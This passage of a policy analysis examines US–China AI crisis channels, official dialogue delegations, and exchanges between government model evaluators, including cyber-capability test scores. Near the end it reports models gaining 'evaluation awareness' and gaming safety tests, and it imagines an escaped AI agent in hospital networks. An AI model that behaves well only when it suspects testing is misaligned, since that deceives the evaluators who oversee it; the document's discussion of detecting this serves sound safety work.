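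Chinese scholars put more weight on the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military strength, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open when it builds crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance, and that this requires a high level of secrecy. Freeman and McFarland report both arguments. Zhao adds that China and Western countries disagree about which military behaviour is risky. He also thinks Beijing favours private, direct messages between the two governments when it is truly worried about escalation, which fits what happened in 2020.

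The PLA textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* (2020) treats communication as something to ration, saying officers should "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". Morris and Marcrum, who quote this passage, conclude that Beijing uses hotlines to stall and gain leverage. Some Chinese commentary is more favorable to communication. Hai (2026), in *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders’ meeting*, blames Pelosi for the 2022 break in contact but concedes that the blocked channels made every incident near Taiwan more dangerous.

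Most of these reasons concern warships and nuclear weapons, and an AI accident doesn't raise the question of where the US Navy may sail. But the suspicion behind the seatbelt argument could still apply. According to the AP report, Chinese leaders see the hotline as an American way of "talking their way out of blowback". An American who calls to explain that the agent in a Shanghai hospital escaped by accident will sound like they are doing that. The call is more likely to work if the caller starts with what the hospital needs, such as the agent's addresses and the passwords to cancel, and explains the accident later.

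The record is less encouraging for an accident that begins in China. If a Chinese company's AI agent were loose in American networks, Beijing would be the embarrassed side and would have less to gain from talking quickly. Washington should expect to wait longer for a reply, and the remedies below matter most in that case.

### Permission given in advance

Advance authority is permission, given before anything has happened, for a lower-ranking official to send, receive or acknowledge certain messages. For AI, the leaders of each country could approve a few sentences once, in a quiet month:

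- We have received your message, and a technical specialist is reading it.
- Please send the name of the model, the time it was last seen and the addresses it is using.
- We do not yet know whether this system comes from our country.

None of these sentences admits fault or promises action. Karson and Koh would also limit the channel to technical facts and exclude discussion of blame, which makes such sentences easier to approve.

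Sedney's account gives some reason for hope. The Chinese staff answered the calls that were plainly within their instructions, and advance authority would put an AI acknowledgement in the same class as a holiday greeting. There is also a precedent in space. According to Zhao, when two satellites are about to collide, an American operations centre can warn its Chinese counterpart without going through the foreign ministry. He doesn't say how quickly the Chinese centre replies.

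The 2015 rules already allow delegation, but that did not help Austin in 2022 or 2023. They let a government delegate one call at a time, after the request has come in, so a senior official still has to decide during the dispute. Advance authority would move that decision to a calmer time. Leaders could still withdraw the authority, and nobody outside Beijing can know whether they would keep it in place during a dispute over Taiwan.

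Washington also has to decide who has the authority to answer. Asia Society's analysts note that CAISI can only make recommendations and that no single American agency is in charge of decisions about advanced models. Morris and Marcrum thought in 2022 that the National Security Council, the president's coordinating staff, had too few people to manage a crisis with China smoothly, and they proposed a fixed chain of command with points of contact that officials could rehearse. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to learn of breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator. Neither government's September announcement of the incident channel, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), names the office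 that will answer.

### A text line with receipts

Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's idea of a text-only line on which the recipient can confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, over telegraph equipment, so that each side had time to read carefully before responding. A text line suits the Chinese system because no individual has to talk to a foreigner in real time and a junior official can confirm receipt without committing anyone. It also leaves a written record that translators can work from.

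The Chinese crew in 2016 acknowledged the radio messages but kept the drone, which shows the limit of this remedy. A receipt would be more useful in an AI emergency. The Americans needed the Chinese to agree to return the drone, whereas a warning can help without any agreement. A hospital that knows which addresses to block can do so even if Beijing never replies.

The receipt has to come from a person, however. An automatic receipt would prove only that the equipment works, and OpenAI's email to Australia sat in a working inbox for almost 36 hours. A good rule would require a named duty officer to read the message, confirm it within a few minutes and say who will look at it next.

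### People who leave

Contacts change jobs, and sometimes lose them suddenly. China had three defence ministers in 2023. Wei Fenghe retired in March. His successor, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, which made contact awkward, and he disappeared from view months before his removal in October. Dong Jun took over in December, according to SpaceWar. In April 2026, the White House forced out the head of CAISI, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic. The channel that opened with the 2024 Geneva meeting did not continue after the US administration changed.

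Freeman and McFarland propose a nonpartisan coordinator for relations with China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when presidents change. Such a person could remember what both sides meant by "loss of control" two years earlier. But the proposal provides continuity only on the American side, since Washington has no influence over who leaves office in Beijing. Freeman and McFarland also do not discuss the risk that Beijing would see a career official who outlasts presidents as speaking for none of them. The Burns case suggests that a White House may not leave a technical appointee alone even if the post is meant to be nonpartisan. The coordinator would be most useful keeping the procedures and introducing each new set of officials to the other side, while someone else has the authority to answer.

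Relying on a named individual also creates a problem of rank. AFP's *Bad connections* (2021) reports that Chinese officials rebuffed Austin three times in 2021. He had reportedly asked for Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the Chinese armed forces, and the dispute was about whether Xu was the right person for him to call. A dispute over rank should not delay an AI warning.

A staffed desk avoids this because the message goes to an office, where whoever is on duty may open it, even if a particular official is on holiday or has retired. But a desk builds less trust than Milley and Li could, and a night officer who has never met anyone from the other country will be slower to judge whether a strange warning is sincere. It makes sense for the desk to receive and confirm messages, and for named specialists, with named deputies, to take over the conversation. On the Chinese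 side, the telecommunications directorate would also need to know in advance that an AI message goes to the CAC's specialists as well as to the diplomats. Otherwise, it will have to decide where to send an unfamiliar kind of message during a crisis.

### Civilian or military hosts

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel, with the State Department and CAISI representing the United States and the Foreign Ministry and the CAC representing China. They argue that military institutions are especially sensitive to political shocks, though they add that no US–China channel is immune.

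The record supports this only weakly. Kimmel points out that after Pelosi's visit, China suspended climate and law-enforcement talks as well as military ones. Civilian channels also failed in earlier crises. Jiang refused Clinton's call in 1999, and in 2001 both the foreign ministry and the PLA left American calls unanswered for hours. In 2014 China left a cybersecurity working group after Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the PLA, yet the two militaries concluded two agreements on avoiding accidents that same year. The 2014 case is the closest to AI, since an AI channel would also handle computer break-ins, and in that case military contacts held up better than civilian ones.

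Civilian contacts have a small advantage in how soon they resume after a suspension. In November 2022, about three months after the suspension, Biden and Xi agreed to resume "a range of dialogues", while the top military contacts needed a second agreement a year later. Even three months is a very long time for an incident channel to be closed.

The military lines are also busier now than they were then. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, for the fourth time according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two governments have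 also said they will finish a memorandum on the subject. Freeman and McFarland caution that Beijing has often negotiated such mechanisms after a crisis and then not used them in the next one.

Godek and Elmgren would send military AI problems in the physical world to the existing defence channels, and would include both military and civilian cybersecurity representatives in the subgroups of their proposed dialogue. The defence channels are a reasonable place to report a drone that strays near a warship. An AI agent in the computers of a port that serves both cargo ships and the navy would concern both kinds of cybersecurity representative. Requiring each to copy messages about it to the other immediately would be safer than asking the sender to choose between them.

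A channel's prominence may matter more than who hosts it. In the 1950s, while President Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons, the United States and China quietly began regular talks and kept them going until 1971, even though they did not recognize each other. By some accounts the meetings were little more than organized shouting. But few people were watching, so breaking off the talks would have sent a weak signal. The AI channel began as an announcement at a presidential summit, which makes it tempting to suspend. Once it exists, the two governments could protect it by talking about it less and leaving its daily work to officials the press doesn't follow.

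## Official dialogues and who sits on the delegations

When a cabinet secretary and a vice-premier lead an official dialogue, what they say counts as their governments' position. The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI in 2024, let the talks lapse, and resumed them in 2026 with far more senior people.

### The official track from 2023 to 2026

| Date and place | Who met | What came of it |
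|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| May 2024, Geneva | Delegations from both governments | Little progress |
| November 2024, Peru | Biden and Xi | Both affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to open an AI dialogue |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First session, with a US proposal for incident alerts |
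| Late September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Agreement on an incident channel and another session by November |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Spoken commitments only, as far as AI is concerned |

The official track has come closest to a shared rule with the 2024 nuclear statement, in which both presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". As MacCarthy and Schonander point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), neither promise depended on the other. Each government had its own reasons for wanting a human to make that decision, and the negotiators had to settle only when and in what setting to announce it.

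The talks ended when the American administration changed. MacCarthy and Schonander date their revival to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks after the announcement.

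Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue".

In September, Bessent met He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent then told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In a CNBC interview relayed by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he described an emergency hotline as part of the agreement. But Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the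 alert system, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). It accepted within days, when Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says they cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The difference matters for an incident channel because a dialogue that also covers benefits gives the Chinese side a reason to raise access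 to technology at any session.

### The session due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the next round to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", and build the direct channel for serious incidents. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In the account on Phoenix's Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and only Bessent mentioned risk alerts.

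When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only that sentence on AI and does not mention the dialogue or the channel.

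The Americans claimed more. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to conventional war. However, no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Both presidents affirmed the 2024 principle, but the only public evidence for the wider version is Bessent's interview.

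None of these accounts describes the Shenzhen meeting as a session of the dialogue. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants, partly online. This single report, published before that date, is fair evidence of a plan, but it cannot show that the delegations met, and it names no expected participants.

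Two months after the presidents agreed to the notification channel, neither government had publicly named a contact for urgent warnings. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters in mid-November that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials and that the channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A day later, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. The announcements from Shenzhen provided none of these details.

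### The Geneva mismatch

The 2024 meeting is the usual example of a dialogue that failed because the wrong people attended. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials. As a result, they say, the talks veered from AI risks and ways to reduce them to political and trade concerns.

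Both leaders of the American delegation held policy posts, so the two delegations differed mainly in their other members. An American specialist who wanted to explain how a model might help someone build a weapon had no specialist in the other delegation to explain it to.

Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives more weight to what each side wanted. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), he writes that the Americans came for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China. The two accounts also differ somewhat on the American agenda, since MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI.

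These explanations are hard to separate, because a government usually picks its delegates after deciding what it wants. Still, the instructions seem to matter more than who the delegates are. If Beijing had sent engineers who test models, with the same instruction to seek relief from chip controls, they would have understood the American presentation and then asked about chips. If it had sent the same diplomats with an instruction to learn about loss of control, they could have taken a technical paper home for specialists to read.

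Later events are consistent with this. Six months after Geneva, the two presidents made their nuclear statement on a subject where they already agreed. In September 2026, the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc, and the two governments went from an American proposal to an agreed channel in less than a week. Two economic officials led those talks, and nobody has claimed that technical experts were decisive.

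But both results were short political commitments that did not require anyone to understand a model. Agreeing on when an AI agent counts as "uncontrolled" does require that understanding, as does comparing two testing methods. Once the aims are close enough for talks to reach such questions, a delegation of generalists would become the obstacle. The claim about the composition of delegations therefore applies better to future talks than to what happened in Geneva.

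China also has more people to send than it did in 2024. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to Anthropic's. Singer thinks the two sides can now have a conversation that was impossible in Geneva, because both accept that the extreme risks are real.

### Finance officials in the lead

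The 2026 dialogue has solved one problem from Geneva. Bessent and He already accept each other as counterparts, which avoids the kind of dispute over rank that kept the US defense secretary from a call with a Chinese general in 2021. They also know each other from the trade talks. China openly treated the September session as part of those talks, as the title and summary of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) show, and 聯合新聞網 places the preparations for November under the same trade mechanism.

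Economic officials have some advantages as contacts. They meet often, because tariffs and farm purchases need constant attention, and both men have reason to keep the relationship going. Each can probably take an urgent matter to his president faster than the head of a technical agency could. Bessent also has a direct interest, since he had warned by May that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and a finance ministry understands that kind of emergency.

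The main drawback is that AI safety becomes tied to the trade dispute. A trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and in September Bessent would not say that the two countries had agreed to extend it, according to 信報. By late November the truce was still fragile, and its future seemed to depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. If trade talks collapsed, the two sides would lose the mechanism they use to prepare their AI sessions, and the two officials now in closest contact would be the ones in dispute.

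A second drawback is that the lead negotiators are removed from the people who know the technology. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent, the American lead negotiator, has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ. Bessent plays down the difference, but he still has to borrow his experts from a department with which he has disagreed in public over China. He Lifeng has a similar problem, since the CAC and the foreign ministry would have to provide most of the expertise and message-handling on his side.

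Other delegation leaders would have other weaknesses. Diplomats are practised at producing text that both sides accept, which would be useful given that the understandings from Shenzhen were unwritten. But diplomats depend on specialists as much as finance officials do. Regulators such as the CAC can demand answers from companies in their own country, though the United States has no federal equivalent. Technical staff would understand a warning best but have the least power to act on it.

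In July there was a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this would give the first meeting a political tinge. They quote Triolo, who thought senior politicians would be useful only if each government also sent people with first-hand knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence and the work of AI laboratories. The same objection applies to He and Bessent, but it would largely disappear if each brought a few specialists with the standing to speak in the session, and if those specialists stayed in touch after the meeting.

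The dialogue also has no formal place for AI companies, and Lim and Kok say private-sector involvement is missing. Singer recommends that the US government prepare with the leading developers, partly so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets, while taking the companies' own interests into account. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the two sides would use an alert mechanism effectively.

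### Exchange or negotiation

Analysts disagree about what delegates should do at the meetings. MacCarthy and Schonander describe most of the American positions while arguing for their own.

| Position | What the two sides would do | What each would give up |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Share ways of testing models and reducing risks | Nothing |
| Matt Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment) | Act in parallel and keep each other informed | Nothing it would not have given up anyway |
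| Triolo | Build a crisis mechanism and define red lines | Some freedom of action |
| Chris McGuire (former Biden administration official) | Reach agreements on AI safety | Some AI development in China, and modest limits on US capabilities |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Keep talking, on the basis of "respect, fairness and reciprocity" | Not stated |

MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange with no quid pro quo. Specialists from the two governments would meet often to discuss a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, AI help with weapons of mass destruction and failures that damage critical infrastructure. Red lines could come later, once the two sides had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Sheehan's idea of parallel action, in which a government would test its models because it thinks testing wise, whether or not the other does. They cite the nuclear statement as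 an example of what such talks can produce.

McGuire's proposal is the most ambitious and the closest to arms control. He expects safety agreements to constrain Chinese development to some extent and American capabilities modestly. Each government would have to verify the other's compliance, which is difficult with software. But he agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that export controls should stay out of the talks, and Singer also rejects any deal that exchanges "chips for safety".

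Triolo's position is the most relevant to an emergency. He thinks the two governments could define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They are probably right about some items on his list. A red line on cyber operations, for example, would bind each government's own agencies, and neither could easily tell whether the other was respecting it. But both governments want to hear quickly about model theft by a criminal group, and neither would give up a capability by promising to notify the other.

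Separating promises to notify from promises to refrain removes much of the disagreement. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for "a commitment to reach out" between meetings when something urgent happens. The two sides would still have to negotiate what counts as urgent, what the message should contain and who should receive it. That small negotiation can go ahead while everything else remains an exchange.

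A firm promise to share information about AI accidents is worth having, because without one each side can send very little, especially when one of its own companies caused the accident. A promise made beforehand gives officials on the embarrassed side a reason to speak.

Chinese officials and scholars put more weight on the terms of the relationship. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Guo said on 28 September that China was ready to continue exchanges with Washington through the AI dialogue and similar frameworks, and tied them to respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI worldwide. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing objects to safety measures that could limit its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that cooperation would be possible only on certain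 issues of common interest, because China sees the American approach to AI as zero-sum.

American statements partly support these suspicions. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concluded in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. He seems to be right, and American officials would probably not deny it.

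Even the list of excluded subjects can favor one side. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls and access to American models out of the talks, although Beijing has sought concessions on chips. In return, Washington would not use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Each side would give up a demand, but a Chinese negotiator may reasonably think that China would give up two, one on chips and one on model access.

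Reciprocity is easier to achieve in an incident channel than in the rest of the dialogue, because both sides can answer the same questions about the same kinds of event, whatever their positions in the race. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point to Lim and Kok, saying that a notification mechanism does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. He said it would need designated points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency communication procedures.

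### The dialogue on the three tests

The official sessions are too infrequent for the two governments to reach each other through them in an emergency. If the November session took place as planned, it came 68 days after the New York session. At that rate, an emergency that began at a random moment would on average be 34 days from the next session. The previous gap, between Geneva and New York, was 28 months. Between sessions, the two sides still have the direct contact described by people briefed on the talks, and it has survived some strain. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and Bessent and He still met twelve days later. A new American rule on chip exports took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

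Both sides could see those disputes coming, though, and both wanted the meetings to take place. Nobody has tried the contact in an emergency or during a serious quarrel over Taiwan. If Washington raises an alarm at 3 p.m. in winter, it is 4 a.m. in Beijing, and a vice-premier's staff must decide whether to wake him.

Bessent and He have the authority to speak for their governments on most matters, and can get a decision from their presidents on the rest sooner than almost anyone else. Their weakness is that the two sides have no common record. In May, September and November, Bessent described more than Beijing had confirmed at the time. Beijing accepted the channel a few days later, but it has not publicly confirmed the understanding on military decisions. A duty officer in either capital who had to act on such an agreement would need it in writing.

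Neither leader is technically fluent, since neither tests models or has worked in a body that does. Specialists on their teams might make up for this, but reports of the September session name only the two chairs, and the report that gave a date for the November session named no one.

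## Exchanges between government evaluators

Officials who lead a dialogue need someone to explain what a warning means, and government evaluators are among the few public employees who can. Evaluators give an AI model dangerous tasks under controlled conditions and report how far it gets. If American and Chinese evaluators knew each other and ran similar tests, one could describe a model's behaviour and expect the other to ask useful questions about it.

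### How evaluators test a model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assesses how well the model could attack computers.

The evaluators used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent weaknesses in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The other test is a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the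 best American models, and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten.

These numbers depend on choices the evaluators made. They switched off the safeguards on the American models to see the most that each could do. The simulated network has no defenders, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded bank. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Two competent institutes could easily report different scores for the same model.

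### How an exchange between rivals could run

The two sides would first have to agree on a risk. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start, specifically cyberattacks and biological misuse. Singer and other American analysts list similar risks. The two sides may also be able to agree on loss of control. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

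The specialists would then write a protocol that sets the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring method. Each side would run the protocol on the same openly released model, which evaluators in Beijing and Washington can both download. Testing one Chinese and one American model would mean that neither country is the only one under examination.

Comparing the results is the most useful step. Suppose the American team finds that a model completes 83 of 100 tasks and the Chinese team gets 87. Those results agree, because a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI safety institute. If the Chinese team got 50, the two methods would differ somewhere. One team may have allowed fewer attempts,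 or used an AI judge that mistook partial answers for refusals. The specialists would learn a lot about each other's work by finding the cause.

Afterwards each country could run the same protocol on its own unreleased models and keep the results to itself. In an emergency, the two countries would then have a common scale. If an American official reported that an escaped model usually gets to step 28 of the simulated attack, a Chinese evaluator who had used that test would know what to expect from the model.

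### The proposal to share methods and keep findings

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) suggested that in such exchanges the two countries should discuss how to look for risks but leave out the specifics of what they find.

Discussions of testing would focus mainly on red teams, groups that look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. American and Chinese specialists could discuss how to design red-team experiments, how to replace some of the human testers with AI models, and how to test agents that write code or browse the web. They would not share their specific tactics.

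Knight and Singer apply the same rule to laboratory studies, in which people with different levels of training try to make a substance with and without an AI model's help. The two sides could compare safety procedures and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials without revealing how their experts get a model to help. They could also discuss safeguards that work from outside a model, such as content filters and limits on use, but would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

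Exchanges between government evaluators have a precedent in the Cold War, when American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that earlier contact between the two countries was an important reason this sharing succeeded. A lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that contact between experts is worth having before anyone knows what they will need to share.

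Knight and Singer also cite the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and brought its rules closer to foreign standards. That case is a weaker guide because rules on gene editing did not require either country to risk revealing military or commercial secrets.

### What a method can give away

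The Canadian guide starts from openness and then lists what evaluators should hold back: datasets with dangerous content, insights from attacks on a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might use for training. It distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developers of the model. A Chinese government evaluator is a government body, but few in Washington would call it trusted. Treating it as a member of the public with better questions seems about right for peacetime. Together with Knight and Singer's rule, that gives roughly this division:

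| What an evaluator could share | What it might give away | Share with a rival in peacetime? |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of a test and the harm it looks for | Which dangers worry the sender | Yes |
| Number of attempts, scoring and statistics | Very little | Yes |
| How a dataset was made, with invented examples | Little, if the examples are harmless | Yes |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | Ways to make a model more capable | Case by case |
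| Full sets of questions on weapons or hacking | Dangerous knowledge, and the test itself | No |
| Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | A means of misusing the sender's models | No |
| Results for unreleased models | Abilities and weaknesses | No |

The difficult row is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's performance. To learn the most that a model can do, a tester gives it better tools, clearer instructions and more attempts. An attacker or a rival company would do the same to get more out of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledges that in some areas testing for an ability can be close to building it, and calls such discussions "delicate but doable". Its example of something worth sharing is a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

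That principle is sensible, but nobody can calculate those percentages in advance, so it works better for ranking techniques than for setting a limit. Confidence intervals, for example, add nothing to a model's abilities, while a new way of chaining tools together might add a great deal. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, likewise conclude that the risks and benefits depend on the specific area of work.

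A method can also lose its value once the other side knows it, because developers can train a model to do well on a known test, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data. That is one reason the US government wants its own tests. CAISI's partner Scale AI, an American company, built a test of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem and kept the data private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In an exchange, rivals could compare results on public tests while each side kept a private set for its own decisions.

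Models have also begun to recognize tests. Chinese models went from almost no "evaluation awareness" to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), and DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted while working that its scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is a problem for evaluators in both countries. It would make a good early topic, because a detection method would help each side check its own models and do little to improve them.

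Even close allies have not settled what to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) offers only a tentative proposal for the two institutes and stresses that the factors behind each decision keep changing. Two rivals would need a written list of what they will share, and they would need to review it regularly.

Knight and Singer's rule suits peacetime, but it would hinder warnings in an emergency. A warning consists of findings, such as which model is loose, what it can do and perhaps which weakness would stop it. If thieves were running a stolen American model against Chinese hospitals, the most helpful thing Washington could send might be a prompt that makes the model shut down, which evaluators would normally keep secret. Each government would have to decide beforehand which findings its specialists may release in an emergency and who may approve releasing others.

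### The international network and China's absence

Ten governments already run an exchange of this kind, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

In July 2025 some members blocked a proposal to rename the network, though all ten agreed to keep working together despite diverging national policies (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). By December, after Britain led calls for a change, they had accepted the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). Britain is coordinating the network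 in 2026.

Members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025 and published the results of a third exercise in July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

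The United States seems to have played little part in the second and third joint testing exercises. Australia's list of participants in the second and UK AISI's list for the third each include nine members but not the United States, although Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* reports ten participating countries. If the United States did not take part, it has less practice at joint testing than its membership suggests.

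The exercises aimed to improve methods more than to rank models, and they mainly produced agreement on how to test. By February 2026 members agreed that others should be able to repeat a test, that evaluators should read transcripts of what a model did as well as its score, and that safeguards may work differently in different languages, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not yet settled what information evaluators should share. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when the network completed its first guidance document. It covers choosing tests, comparing results and elicitation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

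China was not a founding member and is not on the list published after the Seoul meeting. The network's own accounts don't explain why, and neither do MacCarthy and Schonander, who call the exclusion unfortunate. One obvious obstacle is that China had no single institute to send. Another is that the network depends on trust. The Canadian guide names the network's members among those who could receive methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and that advice would have to change if China joined.

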